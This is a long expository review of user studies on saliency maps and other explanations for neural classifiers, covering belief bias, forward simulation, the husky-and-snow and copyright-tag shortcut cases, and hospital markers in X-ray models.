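Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds can fly.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) argues that participants' beliefs also distort tests of explanations. Researchers often test explanations with forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. If the model usually gives the answer people would give, they can predict it correctly without learning anything from the explanation.

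To test this, the researchers used two language models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One was fairly accurate. They trained the other to follow a crude rule of finding the last word of the question and selecting the first place it appears in the passage. Participants read a question and a passage, tried to predict which words the model would select, and then saw its actual answer. Some participants also saw the ten words that an attribution method had ranked highest.

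| | Accurate model predicted correctly | Crude model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Gradient method | 79% | 69% |

Without explanations, participants who saw the crude model gave the true answer 48% of the time. They kept doing this despite seeing the model's answers, and didn't discover its simple rule. This is good evidence that people rely on their own answer when they have no better guide, although some may not have tried hard to find the rule.

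Integrated Gradients looked better than the gradient method for the accurate model but worse for the crude one. Researchers who had tested only the accurate model would have recommended Integrated Gradients.

In a second experiment, participants compared the words highlighted for two models and chose the model they expected to perform better. When one model was accurate and the other followed the crude rule, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with the gradient method. When the weaker model was smaller but sensible, they chose correctly 85% of the time with the gradient method but 52% with Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing. In this second comparison, half of the comments about Integrated Gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for the gradient method.

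The complaint doesn't show that Integrated Gradients was wrong. González and colleagues leave open that its highlights were more faithful and that an expert could have used them better. The success rates in the first experiment may also have a simpler cause, which is that the ten highlighted words often included the model's answer.

### Do people prefer human-like evidence?

The best test would vary the evidence and keep everything else the same. For the boat photograph, researchers could draw two smooth maps of equal size, one highlighting the boat and the other the water. They would show both with the same label and the same information about the classifier's accuracy, and ask people how much they trusted the classifier. Repeating the test with blocky maps would measure how much neatness affects that trust, and a group shown no map would provide a baseline.

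None of the studies above did all of this. HIVE mainly measured general trust. The studies by Mohseni and Zhao found signs that people like maps that are smooth or cover the whole object, but couldn't separate these preferences from one for human-like evidence. Schuff's study used random colours to separate a word's meaning from its stated importance, so it isolates the reader's own opinion better than the others. But it measured how people read an explanation, not whether they liked or trusted it.

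Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test of trust in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, varying whether a system's explanations made sense to people. Participants who saw the less meaningful explanations underestimated the system's accuracy, and the accuracy they had observed didn't account for this. The result supports the causal claim, but a weak explanation may also make a system look broken. Ruling that out would require less meaningful explanations that are as clear and orderly as the others but cite evidence people wouldn't use.

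*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied both the accuracy of a classifier and the faithfulness of its explanations. Adding an explanation to the best classifier, which was 97% accurate, lowered trust whether the explanation was faithful or random. The researchers suggest that people expected human-like reasoning, and that even faithful explanations disappointed them by reflecting statistical patterns instead of causes. This is plausible, but trust could also have fallen because any explanation gives people something to object to. With a 76% accurate classifier, people followed the system most often when explanations were faithful and least often when they were random, so they weren't simply averse to statistical evidence.

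Other studies found that explanations made people more confident or more likely to accept an AI's decisions, but didn't test whether human-like evidence was the reason. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and others with over 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones.

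The content of an explanation seems to matter in some cases. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied people who judged news articles with help from a language model. Explanations that pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article had more influence on their decisions. Participants also became more confident when the model's label differed from the reference label. The first result fits the projection account because a person might cite the same evidence, but specific evidence is also easier to check than a vague claim.

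There is reasonable evidence that human-like explanations gain some extra trust, though how much is unknown, especially for heat maps. There is stronger evidence that people often trust a system for other reasons.

### Attempts at a remedy

Schuff and colleagues tried two changes to the display of highlighted words. The first replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same space, which removed the effect of word length. The second adjusted each word's colour to offset the error they predicted people would make, based on their first study. It stopped ratings from drifting during the session, but introduced a different distortion for word length. Neither change removed most of the other effects. The researchers think the influence of people's own beliefs varies too much from person to person for one correction to suit everyone.

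Training a network until its explanations look sensible doesn't necessarily make it rely less on shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found this in experiments with known shortcuts.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tried to teach people which conclusions an explanation doesn't support. They first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees mostly understood what each explanation showed directly, but they made up reasons to draw further conclusions from it. One explanation was a set of curves that showed how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed. All nine used the shape of these curves to rank the features by importance to the current score, even though the curves don't show that importance.

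Giving the interviewees more explanations didn't reliably correct these mistakes. One person wrongly ranked the features from the curves, then treated a list of importance scores as confirmation that this was a valid way to read the curves. This is closer to confirmation bias in Nickerson's sense than the HIVE result is, because the person already had a belief and interpreted new evidence to fit it.

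The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that responds to questions in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that question.
3. If it can't, explain why.
4. Show another explanation that can answer it.

They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either importance scores or the curves. One group saw only the explanation, another used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last used the full chatbot. The chatbot groups asked at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

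| | Explanation only | Chatbot explains the limits | Full Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements, though participants with the full version still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The full version also improved accuracy on the questions that participants could answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for importance scores. The improvements therefore can't come only from people learning to choose "cannot tell" whenever they are unsure, though a chatbot that keeps pointing out limits might teach that too. But the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and no group spent the extra time in another way. The test also came straight after the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

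Xuan and colleagues used credit data, and most participants probably had weaker expectations about it than they would about a photograph. A chatbot like the Explanation Navigator could remind users that a heat map shows only a location. Users would still need separate evidence that the map was faithful, because the Explanation Navigator corrects how people interpret an explanation but doesn't check whether the explanation is true.

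## Whether explanations help people predict a network

People can like or trust an explanation without learning anything about the network from it. To test what people have learned, researchers ask them questions whose answers can be checked against the network's behaviour, such as which feature mattered more, what the network will answer for a new picture, or whether it has a hidden defect.

### A test with captions

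*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, the method that scores whole concepts. The researchers also tested whether people could tell from saliency maps if a network relied more on a picture or its caption. They used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each captioned with a word at the bottom. The word always named the object in one network's training pictures and was random in another's. To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers tested them on pictures without captions. Accuracy for cabs stayed high, so they concluded that the picture mattered more than the caption.

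Fifty people then saw maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four pictures of one class with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They identified the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

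For cabs, people thought the caption mattered more than the image to the network trained with correct captions, and saw no difference between the two for the network trained with random captions. Projection doesn't explain this well, because most people would recognise a cab by looking at the cab. The maps may have marked the lettering whether or not the network relied on it, as happened in the watermark experiment. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not.

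The correct answer is less certain for the network trained with correct captions. Its accuracy without captions shows that it could recognise a cab from the picture, but it may still have relied on the caption when both were present. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with animals and backgrounds. The answer is more certain for the network trained with random captions, because those captions carried no information about the class.

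### Predicting whether a network will see a horse

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested forward simulation by asking 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar pictures with the network's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself.

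Participants with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs, and it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps didn't affect people's confidence. Showing the network's numerical scores made no clear difference to accuracy.

The network was right about six of the 14 photographs, or 42.9%, but participants predicted that it would be right 67.3% of the time. Their predictions were 79.4% accurate when the network correctly detected an animal, 46.9% when it detected one that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one. Even the participants with maps scored below 50% on both kinds of error. However, someone who recognised every animal and always expected the network to agree would have scored 42.9% overall. Participants without maps scored higher, so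 they had probably learned something from the examples.

The maps also changed what people thought the network responded to. Of the features that participants with maps listed, 83.9% were parts of the animal or things near it, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned general properties such as the background. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may lead people to neglect brightness and contrast, which are properties of the whole picture and hard to mark on a map. The study didn't establish which features the network used, so it doesn't show whether the maps made participants' beliefs more accurate. But a person would look for legs and ears too, so maps that draw attention to them may reinforce projection.

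### Training with maps and testing without them

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, collected data from 1,150 people and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person learned about one network in three sessions:

1. They studied five pictures with the network's answers. Most groups also saw a map for each picture.
2. They predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps.

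The researchers left maps out of the test because a map can reveal the network's answer. If a method marked the top of the picture for one answer and the bottom for the other, people could predict every answer without understanding anything about the network.

The study used three pairs of categories:

- **Huskies and wolves:** the network had learned to classify the animals by the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers built a biased set of photographs similar to one from a well-known earlier study.
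- **Leaves:** the leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so they had to notice details such as veins.
- **Foxes:** ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

For the huskies and wolves and for the foxes, the researchers chose pictures so that the network was wrong about half the time. Someone who relied on their own judgement would therefore score about 50%. They measured the usefulness of a method with a ratio:

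utility = accuracy of people trained with maps / accuracy of people trained without maps

In the last session on huskies and wolves, people trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for those trained without maps. This is a gain of about one and a half pictures out of seven, and a ratio of 1.34. The ratios in the first two sessions were 1.39 and 1.29. The table shows the overall utility across all three sessions, with asterisks marking statistically significant improvements over training without maps.

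| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps clearly helped people discover that the network relied on the background. They helped a little with the leaves, and no method scored above 1.00 for the foxes. The ratios aren't strictly comparable between tasks, because the highest possible ratio depends on how well people do without maps. In the last session on leaves, people without maps predicted 78.6% of the answers, so no method could have scored above 1.27.

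The irrelevant maps marked areas that stand out visually and were the same whatever the network had learned. They didn't help, so the gains for huskies and wolves probably came from information about the network rather than mainly from the closer attention that any map might encourage. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weaker, since the ratios for irrelevant maps were close to 1 and, for leaves, slightly above it.

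### Why the maps didn't help with foxes

Colin and colleagues used the deletion test to check whether maps failed for the foxes because those maps were less faithful. Differences in faithfulness didn't explain the failure. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods that did best on the deletion test were the least useful to people.

Developers therefore can't rely on deletion scores to choose the maps that will help users most. The result doesn't show that faithfulness makes maps less useful, because deletion scores are an uncertain measure of faithfulness and the researchers compared only six methods.

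The maps for the foxes were also no more complicated than the others. The researchers estimated complexity from how well each map's image file could be compressed. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive.

Visual similarity explained the results better. The researchers compared the areas that the maps marked in each of the two classes. Maps were less useful when these areas looked more alike, and for the foxes the areas looked very alike with every method. A map can show that an animal's ears mattered without showing whether the network responded to their width or their pointed tips. Snow and grass look so different that a map only needs to show the location.

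This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The husky network followed one crude rule, while ResNet-50's mistakes about foxes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

### Maps designed to reveal the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether people did better with maps designed to reveal the answer. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience for two tasks.

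In the model selection task, participants judged which of two networks was more likely to be right about whether a photograph contained a train or bus. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as trains or buses. In the simulation task, participants predicted whether blurring a large part of the picture would change a network's answer.

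The researchers drew "oracle" maps according to simple rules. In model selection, if a network detected a train or bus, its map marked a vehicle in the picture, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If the network detected neither, its map marked some other object. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter map, so comparing the two maps would always reveal the right choice. In the simulation task, the oracle maps gave only a general idea of how the network behaved.

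The table shows the average accuracy for participants who had maps both while learning and during the test.

| | Model selection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, none of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant. Only about six people saw each version, so this is weak evidence that oracle maps don't help. Participants with oracle maps scored 7.8 points higher in one task and 11.2 points higher in the other, and the study could easily have missed real benefits of that size. The SmoothGrad results also suggest a lot of random variation. People who had SmoothGrad maps only while learning scored 80.0% in model selection, compared with 48.9% for those who had them throughout.

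Oracle maps seemed to help some people describe the networks. In the model selection task, 5 of the 12 people who saw them mentioned that a network mistook cars or other vehicles for trains and buses, compared with 1 of the 6 people without maps. In the simulation task, though, 5 of the 6 people without maps noticed that if the network hadn't detected a train or bus in the original picture, blurring didn't change its answer, compared with only 4 of the 12 with oracle maps.

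Participants also interpreted the oracle maps in very different ways. One concluded that a network was looking for long horizontal smears. An informative map may therefore be of little use to people who don't know how to read it.

### Finding defective networks

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's answers and saliency maps. They then rated whether they would recommend selling the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings for three of the networks.

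| Map | Normal network | Relied on the background | Trained with some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

When the network relied on the background, most participants said the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. Their ratings still varied widely, and some recommended selling that network. Participants rejected the network trained with wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because of its answers rather than the maps.

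People in this study seem to have compared the maps with what they would have looked at themselves. This comparison exposed a real defect here, but it would also lead people to think less of a network that used reliable evidence people don't use, and to miss a spurious cue on the animal.

Participants might have done better if they had known which defect to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, using three planted cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it switched the network's answer to the class associated with that cue in more than 85% of cases. In normal networks, adding the cue did this in fewer than 10% of cases.

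Saliency maps generally marked the tag when it was visible and the network relied on it. They also tended to mark the tag for networks that didn't rely on it, much as in the watermark experiment. They didn't reliably reveal the blur. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag also has no reason to seek out pictures that contain it, and maps of other pictures can't reveal it.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, and told some of the participants about possible spurious cues. One group saw the training pictures that had most influenced the network's answer. The table shows the median ratings.

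| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Defective network, not told | Normal network, told | Defective network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the defective network only if they knew about the possible cues and had TCAV. That conclusion depends on counting only a median rating below 3 as a rejection. Compared with no explanation, SmoothGrad lowered the defective network's median rating by one point, whether or not participants knew about the cues. TCAV lowered it by one point for participants who didn't know about the cues and by two for those who did. Without an explanation, people rated the defective network at least as highly as the normal one. The SmoothGrad maps therefore seem to have made people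 more suspicious, but not enough to reject the network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a more optimistic reply to *Post hoc Explanations*, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. A good score would show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but people might still overlook it.

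### Planted biases in invented animals

Ratings of whether a network is ready for use only indirectly measure what people have understood. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants in the studies by Adebayo and colleagues may also have noticed the defect without thinking it serious.

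Sixt and colleagues instead asked 240 people which features were relevant to the network. They used computer-generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. Peeky had a pair of legs positioned inwards, and Stretchy had them positioned outwards. When the position was ambiguous, the animal's colour gave a clue to its type. The shape of the blocks was also associated with the type of animal but gave no extra information in ambiguous cases. The background colour was irrelevant.

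The researchers measured which features the network used by changing one at a time. Moving the legs changed its answer in 41.7% of cases, changing the animal's colour in 7.1%, changing the blocks' shape in 3.9% and changing the background in 2.6%. Colour and shape tended to push the network's score in a particular direction, while the background's effect had no consistent direction.

Each participant saw one of three explanations. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how strongly the network's output indicated each animal. Another showed groups of pictures for "concepts" that an algorithm had found in the network. The last showed counterfactuals, pictures gradually altered to change the network's output.

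People identified the relevant features better with the grid than with the concepts. Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid overall and helped people judge some features more accurately. The researchers didn't test saliency maps, where colour would have been hard to separate from shape because both occupy the same pixels.

*Two4Two* (2021), which describes the software behind these pictures, supports including a simple comparison based on examples, because people in earlier studies had relied more on a network's predictions than on explanations. Without such a comparison, a study can make an explanation look useful when people are learning mainly from the predictions. Participants had little prior knowledge of the invented animals to project onto the network, so the study can't show how well a grid would correct strong expectations about real objects.

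### When maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% reported no effect and 29.8% reported harm. The figures total more than 100% because a single study can report several results. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

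Maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or another defect. They didn't help people understand why a network confused similar classes, such as the two foxes. When people had to predict or evaluate the network, maps usually helped more if its answer was wrong. Some of the reviewed studies suggest that maps help people separate how easy a picture is for them from how easy it is for the network, which could weaken projection.

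When people had to classify the picture themselves, maps rarely helped, and only when the network was right. Maps could also make people agree with wrong answers. In one reviewed study, they led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

Müller also found that maps combined with information about concepts consistently helped people more than maps alone. This supports the explanation that people need to know what the network responded to in the highlighted area as well as where the area is.

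Whether an explanation helps can also depend on the method. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 categories, participants saw three pictures with saliency maps. They then estimated the network's accuracy for that category and predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

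| | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

People with Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than people with LIME maps. The differences were small, and part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from the display, because only its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, but without a group that saw no maps, the study can't show whether any of the maps helped.

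Trust and satisfaction did not differ clearly between the groups, so these ratings didn't show which maps were more useful. The mathematical scores didn't either. Guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven scores, but people using Grad-CAM did better than those using guided backpropagation. Within two of the methods, people tended to estimate accuracy better when the maps had better deletion scores, which seems more encouraging than the result from Colin and colleagues. But Kares and colleagues used only 12 categories, so a few unusual ones could have produced this association.

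### Can people overcome projection?

The results for huskies and wolves are the best evidence that people don't always read their own reasoning into a network. The network was wrong about half the time, so to predict its answers, participants had to accept that it was sorting animals by their surroundings. After only five examples with Grad-CAM maps, they got 77.6% of their predictions right.

The cue in that study was simple and easy to see. Anyone can recognize and name snow and grass, and the background largely determined the network's answer. The cue also recurred across the training pictures, each shown with a map and the network's answer, so people could test a guess on the next example.

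When people did worse, they usually lacked at least one of these advantages. A blurred background is easy to overlook, and the difference between two foxes' ears is hard to put into words. Participants in Yang and colleagues' belief projection study saw maps but didn't learn whether their guesses were right. HIVE similarly found that Grad-CAM maps helped people guess a network's wrong answers, but their accuracy was still close to 50%.

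No study has varied visibility, simplicity and repetition separately, so how much each one matters is unknown. They also may not be enough. The captions in the TCAV experiment were visible and appeared in every picture, but participants still did little better than chance. If the maps in that experiment were misleading, seeing more of them wouldn't have helped, because people also need maps that are reasonably faithful to the network.

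For the boat classifier, a single map highlighting the water might look like a mistake. A user would be more likely to discover the rule from a dozen pictures with maps and the network's answers, including an empty lake labelled "boat" and a boat on a trailer that the network missed. The answers alone might be enough, but people in the husky study who saw only pictures and answers predicted just 62.9% correctly after 15 examples.

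## Field cases and studies of practitioners

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The husky and wolf test, in which saliency maps helped people most, follows a smaller and better-known study. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a pretrained neural network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

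The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

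| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped many of these students find the cue. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, as some people did in the later, larger experiment. The study also didn't include a good classifier that students should have kept trusting, so it can't show whether they would have distrusted any map that marked the background. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

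Another experiment in the paper used a naturally occurring flaw in a standard collection of newsgroup posts, which contain headers and author names that help a classifier tell Christian posts from atheist ones. A classifier trained on these posts scored 94.0% on test posts from the collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading features, scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who went by the usual test score would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, without machine learning expertise, were good at picking the better one when they compared the words highlighted for each.

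These people could judge the words only by their meaning, so they relied on their own idea of good evidence. That worked because words about religion, unlike the names of people who posted in the newsgroups, remain useful elsewhere.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known accidental case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises small image patches statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older system.

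For one photograph, layer-wise relevance propagation produced a map for the neural network that marked the horse. The map for the Fisher vector classifier marked almost nothing except the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. The Fisher vector classifier, not the neural network, was therefore relying on the tag.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. They confirmed its influence by editing pictures:

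- When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The network's answer hardly changed.
- When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier answered "horse".

These edits are much better evidence than the map, because Clark and colleagues later found that maps can highlight a watermark whether or not a network has learned to use it. A few edited pictures show that the tag could decide the answer, but not how often it did.

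Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a real case like the boat example. The maps marked the water for the Fisher vector classifier and the boats for the network. The Fisher vector classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while the network's map still marked the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat.

The network also used a shortcut that people had missed. *Analyzing Classifiers* had concluded that deep networks use the object and ignore its context, and listed aeroplanes among the categories for which the network used context least. The 2019 study apparently used the same network, since the two papers report identical scores in all 20 categories. It found that the network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the software fills any gaps by repeating the border pixels, which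 around an aeroplane are mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had overlooked this when they inspected heat maps by hand. They found it with SpRAy, a procedure that sorts maps into groups:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a category and shrink the maps to the same size.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.
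3. Calculate L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has.
4. Count the eigenvalues of L that are zero or close to zero.

If the maps form k groups with no links between groups, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. For example, four maps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers look for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

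SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One group highlighted horses with riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery, and the last two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The grouping doesn't depend on what anyone expects a map to show, but a person still has to decide whether a group reveals a fault.

### Hospital markings in X-rays

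Hospitals use different equipment and treat different patients, so a network can predict a disease partly by recognising the hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% in those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking these X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

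A network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. Within each hospital, where recognising the source doesn't help, it reached only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other. To test the cause, the researchers created training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The table shows the AUROC of the networks trained on these sets, with Indiana as the outside test.

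| Pneumonia rate in training | New X-rays from the two hospitals | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, and it doesn't depend on saliency maps.

The maps helped explain how a network recognised a hospital, but they could also mislead. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its maps of individual X-rays highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But the researchers had adjusted these maps to show only the most influential areas. When they divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 35.7 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering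 the token because the map highlighted it would have left most of the clues in place.

Another network correctly classified every image as coming from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers noticed the likely reasons only when they looked through the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text.

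Some shortcuts might work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues warn that it might then miss patients who haven't been treated yet, the ones an emergency department most needs to find. Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal this problem, because doctors there use chest tubes too.

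Saliency maps contributed more in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). The researchers trained networks the same way as recently published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

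The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on such features by editing the X-rays. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, which controlled for the effect of pasting. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image, where it usually was in the positive X-rays, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

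In this case, the evidence came from the edits, after the maps had suggested where to look. A reader who happened to see only maps that marked the lungs would have had less reason to try the edits.

These failures may have harmed few patients. Imaging Technology News quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one of these models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

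### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often compare a network's saliency maps with the areas that radiologists consider important. For example, *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* uses 20 images to examine how well radiologists, labels and maps agree for a lung cancer detector. Like other comparisons with human markings, these can't distinguish a bad map from a bad model, as the table shows.

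| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the disease | Agrees with radiologists | May disagree |
| Network relies on a hospital marking | Disagrees | May agree |

Radiologists may also overlook a real sign of disease. To find the cause of a disagreement, researchers need a further test, such as removing the marking and running the network again.

Heat maps can match radiologists' judgments even when the data are biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that heat maps marked areas radiologists had also identified as potentially important for COVID-19, but their experiments still pointed to bias in the dataset. Their system also separated the lungs from the rest of the X-ray, which may have made agreement more likely whatever the classifier had learned.

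The level of detail in a saliency map can affect what people notice. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently marked medically relevant areas. Finer maps made with gradients marked similar areas, along with wires, tubes and written annotations. The researchers say only that these additional marks may represent shortcuts. Their caution is sensible because some methods highlight sharp edges, such as those of wires and lettering, regardless of what the network uses.

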